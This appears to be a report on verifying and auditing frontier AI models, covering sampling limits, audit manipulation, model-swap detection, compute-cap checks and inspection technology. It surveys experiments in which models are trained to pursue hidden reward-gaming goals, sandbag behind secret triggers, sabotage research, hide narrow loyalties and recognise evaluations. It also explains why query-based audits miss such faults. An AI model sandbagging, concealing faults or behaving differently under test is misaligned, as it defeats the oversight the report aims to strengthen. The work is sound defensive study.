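If a failure has probability *p* on each random query, the chance of seeing none in *m* queries is (1 − *p*)ᵐ, or roughly e^(−*pm*). A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure therefore requires about ln(20)/*p* queries, or roughly 3/*p*. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that a failure that occurs once in 1,000 queries requires 2,996 queries. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requires about 300,000.

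Collecting 300,000 answers is practical, since it takes three and a half days at one answer a second. Grading them is harder, because nobody will read them all. If grading software wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will produce about 300 false alarms alongside an average of three real failures, and people will have to sort them.

A clean result also shows only that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, with 95% confidence. A service that answers a billion queries a day could still fail nearly 10,000 times a day.

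Testing a model with each question only once can miss harmful answers that it gives rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when asked once, but 74% of them drew at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% on single answers but 64% on repeated sampling, a difference between the two models that a single-answer test would have missed.

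Angell and colleagues can estimate the probability of rare harmful answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples if they have the model's weights. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common. To correct for this, they weight each harmful answer by *P*/*Q*, where *P* is its probability under the original model and *Q* its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

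An auditor without the weights can also do better than random sampling by choosing queries carefully. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) searches in stages for progressively more severe behaviour. It used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of answers that consume excessive computing resources, and its tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But that probability applies to prompts that the method generates, and these may not resemble what customers type. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small test sets to billions of queries, and it too relies on future queries resembling the tested ones.

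None of this helps much with behaviour that depends on a rare input. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain password of 12 random lower-case letters. There are about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ such passwords, so 300,000 guesses have about three chances in a trillion of including the right one. A staged search probably wouldn't help either, because a nearly correct password doesn't make the model behave slightly worse, which leaves the search no trail to follow. Srivastava proves that in the worst case, choosing each query based on earlier answers does no better than choosing at random.

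Triggers can also be unintentional. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on few snowy roads and then sold to someone who lives in a snowy region. The trigger, snow, is rare in the test but common in use, so logs of real use would expose the problem quickly.

Internal access helps if inspectors have a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and recognises when the trigger is active. The number of samples they need then depends on the probe's accuracy rather than the trigger's rarity. By Srivastava's formula, inspectors with a fairly good probe need about 62,000 samples to estimate the risk in use to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.[^1] That margin is far too coarse to measure a one-in-100,000 failure. Inspectors also have to know how accurate the probe is, which is difficult if they have never seen the behaviour they are looking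 for. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that even an auditor with the complete model can fail to detect some hidden behaviour.

[^1]: The formula is (18/γ²*r*²) × ln(12/η), where *r* is the acceptable error, η is the chance of exceeding it, and γ is the probe's quality, from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). The figure here uses γ = 0.8, *r* = 0.05 and η = 0.05.

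### Audits that a company can anticipate

A company that knows the test questions can behave well on those and differently elsewhere. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) recount a Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself and deleted the ads that came up. The regulators therefore saw fewer scam ads than they would have found with other searches.

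Most of the formal results are about measuring the gap in approval rates between two groups for simple yes-or-no models, such as one that approves loans. Much of the reasoning also applies to frontier models, though the specific numbers do not.

A company can often pass an audit by changing very few answers. Suppose an auditor sends 400 loan applications, 200 from each group, and the gap between the groups' approval rates is one percentage point over the limit. Each changed answer moves one group's approval rate by half a point, so two changes are enough.

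The company could also answer honestly during the audit and change the model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the company must keep its answers to the tested questions, since the auditor could ask them again. The paper proves that if the model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no way of choosing questions protects the auditor better than random sampling. Frontier models can memorise a great deal, so they are presumably close to this case.

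Auditors can sometimes catch falsified answers if they know roughly what honest ones look like. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, show that this fails if the company knows this too, because it can pick answers that look both honest and fair. Secret examples with known correct answers work better, but not always. In one experiment, models judged whether people in photographs were smiling, and the unfairness a company could hide shrank towards zero as the auditor asked more questions. On other tasks, some unfairness stayed hidden even with 5,000 questions. Honest models make more mistakes on harder tasks, so falsified answers are easier to pass off as errors.

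An auditor is also more likely to catch manipulation if the company doesn't know which answers will be used. In the protocol that Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose, the company must answer a large set of questions and commit to its answers. The auditor then retrieves some of them through a cryptographic method that hides which ones it took. In the loan example, suppose the company answers 2,000 applications and the auditor secretly uses 400. By their formula, a company that wants to be 95% sure of passing would change about 220 answers, or 11% of the total, instead of two. If the auditor already knows the true answers to five of the applications, and the company fails to recognise each of these as a trap 80% of the time, the chance of catching it rises from about 2% to 37%. The formula gives a sufficient number of changes, so a cleverer company might need fewer. In their experiments,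 the protocol often roughly doubled the detection rate, but the rate stayed low when one group was very small.

A regulator testing frontier models can use a private set of questions that the developer never sees. The Commission can protect such a set through its power to switch off a provider's logs, and the NSA's benchmark is protected because it is classified. A developer can't fake an ability that its model lacks, so the easiest deception is probably to make the model look weaker than it is. Prior knowledge could help inspectors detect this. For example, if a model does very well in general chemistry but fails every question about toxic agents, they should ask why.

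### Is the tested model the one in use?

A test result is useful for enforcement only if it applies to the model that people use. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies a commercial version of this problem, in which a service charges for one model and secretly runs a cheaper one. The service may swap the model for only some requests, or run a compressed copy with less precise weights.

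Statistical tests can detect many such swaps from the answers alone. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes asking simple multiple-choice questions repeatedly. Each model has its own pattern of preferences, so an auditor can compare the answer frequencies with those of a trusted copy. With five questions and 250 requests, the method had high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models. But a change of settings could also trigger an alarm when the model was the same.

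That is a general difficulty, because honest companies run the same model in many different ways. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for this variation. Its test kept false alarms within the permitted rate on all 26 ordinary honest services, and it could detect a swap affecting 10% of requests with a few hundred queries. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) finds that the number of queries needed grows somewhere between 1/*s* and 1/*s*² as the swapped share *s* shrinks, so detecting a 1% swap takes 10 to 100 times as many queries as detecting a 10% swap.

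The size of the service matters much less. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives an example in which a company cheats on 10% of requests and each check catches only 1% of the dishonest answers. Checking about 3,000 random requests gives a 95% chance of catching the company, whether it serves a million requests or a billion. These checks require the company to prove cryptographically how it computed each answer checked.

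The problem is harder for a regulator than for a customer. Anyone can run a trusted copy of an open model, but only the developer has a copy of a closed one, so the developer controls both sides of the comparison. For a released product, the regulator can get around this by opening ordinary customer accounts and comparing their answers with those from its official test connection. For capability tests, however, it wants a version without refusal training or filters, which answers differently by design. The regulator could not infer from the difference whether the two versions share the same underlying abilities. It would need training records of how the developer made one from the other, or perhaps proof from secure hardware, which Cai and colleagues consider promising.

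### A worked check of a computation cap

Suppose the law caps training at 10²⁶ operations and a developer says its new model used about 6 × 10²⁵. Inspectors can estimate the figure in two ways, both from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the time they ran. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so:

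20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵

The architecture estimate starts from the model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training data. Two of these operations produce the model's prediction and four work out how to correct the weights. With 5 × 10¹¹ parameters and 2 × 10¹³ tokens:

6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵

The estimates differ by about 4%. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, and even 30% above the higher figure would be only 8.1 × 10²⁵. With that margin, a breach would be possible if an estimate were above about 7.7 × 10²⁵.

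| Figure | Records that support it |
|---|---|
| 20,000 chips | Purchase records, cloud contracts and a count on site |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second | The manufacturer's specifications, and the number format used in training |
| 40% of top speed | Training logs and the chips' performance counters |
| 90 days | Job schedules, bills and electricity use |
| 5 × 10¹¹ parameters | The weight files, plus the design if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token |
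| 2 × 10¹³ tokens | Data-loading logs and dataset records |

The 40% figure is the least certain number, and the result depends heavily on it. At full speed, the same chips could have performed 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so the chip count and dates alone can't rule out a breach. To hit the cap in that time, the developer would have had to reach 64% of top speed, which is higher than large training runs usually manage. At 40%, it would have needed 145 days.

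Agreement between the estimates is good evidence only if the records behind them come from different sources. A developer that writes both sets of records can make them match, but it would find it much harder to falsify bills from an independent cloud company.

If the chips did more work than training the declared model accounts for, there may be an innocent reason. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ operations that took 1.5 × 10²⁵ because the chips repeated calculations to save memory. Failed experiments and tests of the model also use chips. The developer may also have used more training data than it declared. But if the chips performed 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and training the declared model accounts for only half of them, the rest would be enough to train a second model of the same size. Inspectors would then want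 the full list of jobs and the versions of the model saved partway through training.

The opposite mismatch is harder to explain innocently. If the recorded chips could have done only 3 × 10²⁵ operations, they couldn't have trained the declared model by themselves. The developer may have used undeclared chips or started from an existing model.

Some disputes would be about which computation the law counts. With the same amount of repetition as in that example, a run of 7 × 10²⁵ useful operations would take 1.05 × 10²⁶ on the chips. The European Commission leaves repeated calculations out of its total, so by its rules this run would be under the cap. It counts the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including data the developer discards, but not the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. These rules help decide which models count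 as posing systemic risk. In a cap, the exclusion for parent models would be a loophole, because a developer could train a parent just under the limit and then use nearly as much computation again on its successor.

### Undeclared models and sites

All these methods assume that inspectors know which models and chips exist. The sums can show that a known cluster lacked the spare capacity for a forbidden training run, but they don't cover other clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes this assumption explicit, stating that a developer can account for all its computation only if the inspector has separately verified the total. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls detecting undeclared "dark compute" a critical challenge, although it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater sites large enough to train frontier models. Inspectors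 would have to look for hidden sites through chip sales, electricity use, satellite images and whistleblowers.

Undeclared models are harder to find than undeclared sites, because a dangerous variant can take very little computation to train. Training the example model further on a billion tokens would take 3 × 10²¹ operations, or about six minutes on the 20,000 chips. That is 0.003% of the cap and far smaller than the error in either estimate. Compute accounting could reveal a large secret training run, but to find a variant like this one, inspectors would need the job logs, the stored weights or an employee willing to disclose it.

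## What experiments show about auditors with more or less access

Researchers can check these theoretical limits by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can measure how often auditors with different kinds of access find it and how often those auditors raise false alarms.

### Searching for a hidden goal

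The best-known of these "auditing games" is in Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to raise its score from the software that grades answers during training, even in ways users wouldn't want. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its internals and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send queries, did not.

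That supports Casper and colleagues' view that queries are too weak, but the evidence comes from only one team. The losing team lacked both the internals and the training data, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

Anthropic later had AI agents replay the game, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and read its internals found the goal in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Searching the training data and reading the internals were both key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the figures may be somewhat inflated.

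A larger experiment, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), gave nearly the opposite result. It used 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and had been trained not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. In each investigation, the agent could write up to 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any were right.

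The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% of the time with the best tool, which used only queries. In that tool, a second AI model wrote many varied texts for the altered model to continue, which often drew out things it would not say in a normal conversation. Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped on some models but never matched the best query tools. One of these tools, meant to make models more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models then confessed to misconduct they hadn't been trained in.

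*Pando* (2026) offers a reason that reading a model's internals may add so little. If the model's answers already reveal the rule it follows, reading its internals can't improve the auditor's predictions. On this view, internal access is most useful for finding faults that appear in neither the model's behavior nor its descriptions of itself.

However, the gains from queries depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing their own behaviour. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points on the hardest group, which had been trained on examples of the behaviour and then penalised for confessing.

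The successful query tools also needed more access than a public chat window provides. They let the auditor write the beginning of the model's answer, have the model write the user's side of a conversation, or give the model plain text to continue. A regulator that asks only for "API access" might not get these functions, so its request should list them.

### Where queries worked well

Auditing by query worked even better on simple models that predict a patient's risk. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from stroke patients and made 24 flawed copies. The flaws included underestimating the risk for one group of patients and treating a known danger as protective. GPT-6 Astra, using only queries, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, typically in about 16 minutes.

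*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports a companion experiment on simulated patients in which the AI auditor did about as well with queries as with weights, provided it could run calculations.

These models take a couple of dozen inputs and return a number, so an auditor can change one input at a time and see how the number changes. A chatbot accepts almost any text, which makes that kind of search impossible. The flaws were also large, and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for.

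False alarms were the bigger difficulty. A program could check 1,089 of the problems reported in the stroke models, and 60% of those failed the check, mostly because the effect was real but too small to count. The auditor also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor reported a hidden trait in about half of its attempts on an unaltered Llama model. A regulator would need to check each finding independently before accusing a developer.

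Human review can catch sabotage that an automated audit's own summary misses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and an Anthropic researcher who had two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly. The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of other results.

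This was an easy version of the task. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal anything, and the auditor could read their reasoning, where they sometimes stated their intention to sabotage. The auditor also does this job for Anthropic's real releases.

### A fault with a narrow trigger

The theory predicts that queries will fail to expose a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances. Lamerton and Roger (2026) confirmed this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only in conversations with users who already held extreme views. In those conversations, the models did so about 70% of the time.

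Auditors tried five query methods, with 30 answers for each combination of model, method and level of background knowledge. Even when they knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour, they detected nothing unless they knew which politician the model favoured. When they knew the politician's name, the best method succeeded 17% of the time.

Checking the training data was more productive. An AI monitor read 100 conversations from each of several training sets and rated how worrying each one was. In a set where one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven with the highest rating were planted. In a set where about 3% were planted, one of the three with the highest rating was. These counts are very small, but an inspector needs only one flagged example to know where to look.

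This is the best experimental argument for records access, because an inspector who reads the training data doesn't have to guess the trigger. This inspection works only if the developer hands over the data it really used and that data looks suspicious. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated training data might not look suspicious.

### Telling whether a model is holding back

A capability threshold raises a different problem, sandbagging, where a model performs worse on tests than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which imitated a weaker model unless a secret signal was present. The other three did not sandbag, but the team tried to make them confusing. It gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, and padded the third, a small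 model, with layers that do nothing so that it looked larger.

A second team of three or four people had to find the sandbagging models. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours and could read test transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could train the models further on up to 16 correct answers per test.

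| Model | Truth | Auditors' confidence that it was sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase, the auditors wrote that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Internal readings had correctly indicated deception in Cedar, but they also gave false alarms on honest models, so the auditors didn't rely on them.

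Further training was much better at revealing ability than at identifying sandbaggers. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The team ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking tasks, but later analysis showed that it would probably have caught Oak. Some honest models also improved, so the method produced false accusations.

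Those false accusations matter less to a regulator enforcing a capability threshold, because it needs to know what the model can do, and an honest model that improves sharply after one example probably had most of the ability already. The more serious limitation is that training on other kinds of task didn't work, so evaluators would need a correct answer to the dangerous task itself, which may be classified if the task involves weapons.

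Changing a model's internal activity directly can also recover hidden ability. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, shifted the activity of eleven sandbagging models towards the pattern seen when the models answered honestly. This recovered 94% to 101% of the missing performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as further training did. But the method requires examples of the model answering honestly, which an inspector who doesn't know the trigger may not have. It also failed on a model whose internals had been disrupted in a stronger way.

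Both experiments support the theoretical claim that querying a model can establish only a lower bound on its capabilities. They also suggest that permission to train a model helps an evaluator more than permission to read its internals.

### Reading a developer's research records

Auditors with full records can still miss problems. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), an expert carried out ten AI safety projects honestly and then produced 12 sabotaged versions, in which flawed methods or selective reporting led to a false conclusion. Each of 25 auditors received the final report, code, results and logs of one or more projects. They had 90 minutes per project, AI assistance and unlimited computing power to rerun experiments.

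Given one honest and one sabotaged project, the human auditors rated the sabotaged one as more suspicious 59% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. They fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1, which couldn't run experiments, scored 73% and 32% on the same measures, but the study was too small to show that it was better than the human auditors.

False alarms would make this worse in practice. If 1% of projects were sabotaged, fewer than 2% of the audits that raised suspicion would involve real sabotage.

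These results matter for a regulator that relies on a developer's internal safety tests. Its inspectors probably need far longer than 90 minutes, and should rerun the most important tests themselves. The results are much less relevant to checking a cap on computation, where inspectors add up chips and hours and don't have to judge whether an experiment was well designed.

### Models that recognise tests

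All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 746 test and real-use transcripts and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each commercial family did best. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may well do better.

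A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts in one evaluation. That is a minimum for how often it noticed, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which the same kind of change had little or no effect on open models' answers.

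A model that recognises an official evaluation may deliberately act differently, much as Volkswagen's software changed how its cars ran during emissions tests. This mainly makes low scores and good behaviour less reliable as evidence. A demonstrated ability, such as a working cyberattack, is still evidence of what the model can do.

More access can make tests harder to recognise as tests. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor the instructions, tools and code that a model encounters in real use. Its tests passed for real use 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6% without these materials. The models cheated about as often as before, so in this case the unrealistic tests may not have been misleading. A regulator would have to get such materials from the developer.

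Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the model's safety-related behaviour changed too. An evaluator with access to the weights could run the same test with and without that change and compare the results. *AuditBench* didn't measure this use of internal access, so its results may understate what a regulator would gain from having internal access.

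### Planted faults and real inspections

Planted faults could be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief extra training changes a small, readable part of a model, while a fault that develops over months of ordinary training may be more spread out. Planted faults could also be harder to find, because Taylor and colleagues deliberately trained their models to fool auditors, which a developer would do only if it were dishonest. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. Most of the altered models were also much smaller than today's frontier models.

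The auditors also had unusually favourable conditions. Many were specialists in this kind of work, and all of them received the right model and working tools from hosts who wanted a fair contest. None of the experiments included a company that delayed access, supplied a different model or withheld its logs. Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors not to treat missing files or gaps between logged sessions as signs of sabotage, but an inspector at a real developer would have good reason to ask about them.

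## Trials of technology that lets inspectors look without taking secrets

A real developer risks more than the hosts of those experiments did, because an auditor who can read its weights might also copy them. The inspector also needs to keep the test questions secret. A good inspection method has to let the inspector see enough to judge, leave the weights and training methods with the developer, and give a result that both sides believe. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes the first two aims as a trade-off between transparency and security.

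| Method | What the developer must trust | What the inspector must trust | Largest model so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised work on the developer's premises | The inspectors' discretion | The developer's machines | Frontier models |
| Government secure room | The government's security and staff | That the developer delivered the right weights | Frontier models |
| Remote access | That nobody hijacks an inspector's account | That the developer connects the right model and doesn't read the questions | Frontier models |
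| Secure enclave | The chip maker and the host | The same, plus any code the inspector couldn't check | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software that implements it | The same | 13 billion parameters |

### On the developer's premises

In the simplest arrangement, inspectors sit in the developer's offices and use its computers. The developer gives them accounts, supervises the session and checks their notes before they leave. This requires little beyond people's time, and it works for logs, code and interviews as well as models.

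The weights are fairly safe this way. At two bytes per parameter, the 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier computation example would fill a terabyte, far too much for an inspector to memorize. Training methods are much harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A Lawfare article points out that people can't check a human inspector "down to the byte", as they can a program. Brundage and colleagues would therefore back auditors' duty of confidentiality with professional and, where appropriate, legal sanctions.

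The developer controls what inspectors see on the screen. A dishonest company could show them an edited log or a different model, so inspectors would want to compare what they see with outside records, such as a cloud provider's bills.

### A copy in a government room

A government can inspect a model without using the developer's machines by taking a copy of the weights. The developer encrypts and delivers the files, officials load them onto computers with no outside connection, and inspectors work there until the agency destroys the copy. The inspectors can train the model further or change its internal activity without the developer watching. But the agency needs enough hardware, and just holding a terabyte of weights in memory would take at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

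The main risk is theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers a system can withstand. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes level 1 as stopping amateurs, level 3 as stopping crime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 as protecting a priority target of a state's cyber forces. Irregular, a co-author's company, says in its summary of the same title as the RAND report that the report also identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights.

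A thief needs only one copy, so a company at level 3 that sends its weights to an agency at level 2 has in effect dropped to level 2. Suppose the developer's servers have a 1% chance of losing the weights in a year and the agency's have a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, sending the copy raises the yearly risk of a loss from 1% to about 6%. If three governments each keep a copy on servers with a 5% chance of loss, the risk rises to about 15%.

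A classified government facility with no internet connection may well be safer than a company whose staff use the model weights every day. But few facilities of either kind are likely to withstand the strongest attackers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach that level of protection, which suggests that American developers haven't reached it yet.

### Remote access with a narrow exit

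With remote access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and inspectors connect from their own offices. A gateway limits how much data can leave. If the limit is one gigabyte a day, a thief who has taken over an inspector's account would need 1,000 days to extract a terabyte of weights, but the limit would not stop the thief from taking a training method that fits on one page.

Remote access suits long collaborations because the two sides can keep adjusting the tests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact with the government teams during critical phases of their work on the company's safeguards.

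The weak point is the inspector's questions, which developers usually promise by contract not to record. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, accept that such promises have long kept questions confidential, but argue that they may not prevent accidental leaks into training data. They cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. The European Commission can order a provider to switch off its logs, but doing so makes theft harder to detect.

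### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor or server whose contents its operator can't read. It encrypts its memory with a key it creates at start-up and destroys at the end. It also computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each layer of software it loads, and signs the list of hashes with a secret key the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed list is called an attestation. An outsider who builds the same software from its public source code gets the same hashes, so they can check what program is running before sending it anything secret.

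OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried such technology in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test that used GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for the secrets. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds of that, and most of the rest was spent preparing and approving the code together. At that rate, 20 tests, each depending on the last result, would take an inspector more than nine hours.

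Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, added a way for the public to check that a product runs the model that passed the audit. Their protocol has three steps:

1. If the model is too large, an enclave compresses it and certifies which original the compressed version came from.
2. The developer loads the encrypted model into an enclave and the auditor loads the encrypted test. The enclave publishes the score with the fingerprints of both.
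3. The product also runs in an enclave, which compares the loaded model's fingerprint with the published one and signs each answer.

The third step would largely solve the problem of confirming that the tested model is the one in use. But the prototype was slow because its enclaves couldn't use graphics chips (GPUs), which normally run AI models. A compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, produced 1.84 tokens a second in an enclave, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Five million tokens of test answers would take a month instead of seven hours, and every 100,000 tokens would cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. Compression may also have reduced accuracy, which on one general-knowledge test was 51.4% in the enclave and 58.9% on the GPU.

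Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, and Trask, Messing and colleagues put the slowdown from using them at less than 5%. They used one to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in pilots with two evaluators, Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an AI auditing institute. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the pilots for Google on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial hadn't reached this milestone, because neither side had used its real secrets.

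In this design, one party starts the enclave but gains no special power over it except to switch it off. Both parties check the attestation, then upload their encrypted files and code. Each reviews the other's code before approving the run. A party can black out sensitive passages of its code if software confirms that the hidden passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The enclave then runs the test, releases the result to the agreed recipients, and shuts down.

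The pilot nearly achieved this. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source functions was too much work, so AVERI accepted that it couldn't check all of the code. Google also ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave mainly protects its users against the cloud operator, and here the operator was the company being tested. The pilot is therefore better evidence that Google's weights were safe from AVERI than that AVERI's questions were safe from Google.

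A dishonest host can also attack the hardware. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) cites TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that sign attestations. Anyone with those keys can forge a clean report. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so Imamura recommends a neutral host with no reason to cheat either side, which a regulator could require.

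Larger models also pose a difficulty. The Google pilot used one 80-gigabyte GPU, but a frontier model needs many linked together. The team behind the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between linked chips could reveal information about the model.

An enclave also can't stop a secret from leaving in an approved output. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, found that language models in enclaves can still reveal private data in their answers. They trained the model to resist this and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. In a safety test, though, the monitor could remove the sentence the inspector needs to see.

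### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The developer publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. It then runs the model on a question and computes a proof that those weights produced the answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that checking takes milliseconds to seconds and that producing the proof is the bottleneck.

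Until recently, that bottleneck made the method impractical for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that took 44 minutes per token on a model with 7 billion parameters. Another took 803 seconds for each pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At one pass per token, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) cuts proving time to 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, for the operations it covers and a text of 512 tokens. Its proving time rose 8.3-fold when the model grew 104-fold. If that trend continued up to 500 billion parameters, a proof would take about 11 minutes. If the time grew in proportion to model size, it would take about 84 minutes. Either is far too slow to prove every answer from a popular service, but might be practical for a few hundred answers that a regulator picks at random. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model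 separately, so many machines could share the work, though its published figures are for small models.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposes using such proofs to show auditors that an approved model produced a particular output. Auditors could then catch a company that swaps models, but the proofs wouldn't show that the approved model is safe.

Spot checks are much faster than full zero-knowledge proofs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to every intermediate step of a calculation and then reveals only the values along one path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a full zero-knowledge proof. But the developer has to reveal the weights along that path, so repeated checks could expose much of the model.

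Another option is to rerun the declared model on the same question and compare the answers. The results can differ slightly even when the developer is honest, a problem that *DiFR* addresses. Someone also has to hold a trusted copy of the model. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes keeping that copy inside the developer's facility. Devices on the network cables would record the traffic and give the inspector only fingerprints of it. The inspector would later choose records at random, and the developer would feed the originals into a sealed set of computers that repeats the work and releases a verdict in an agreed format.

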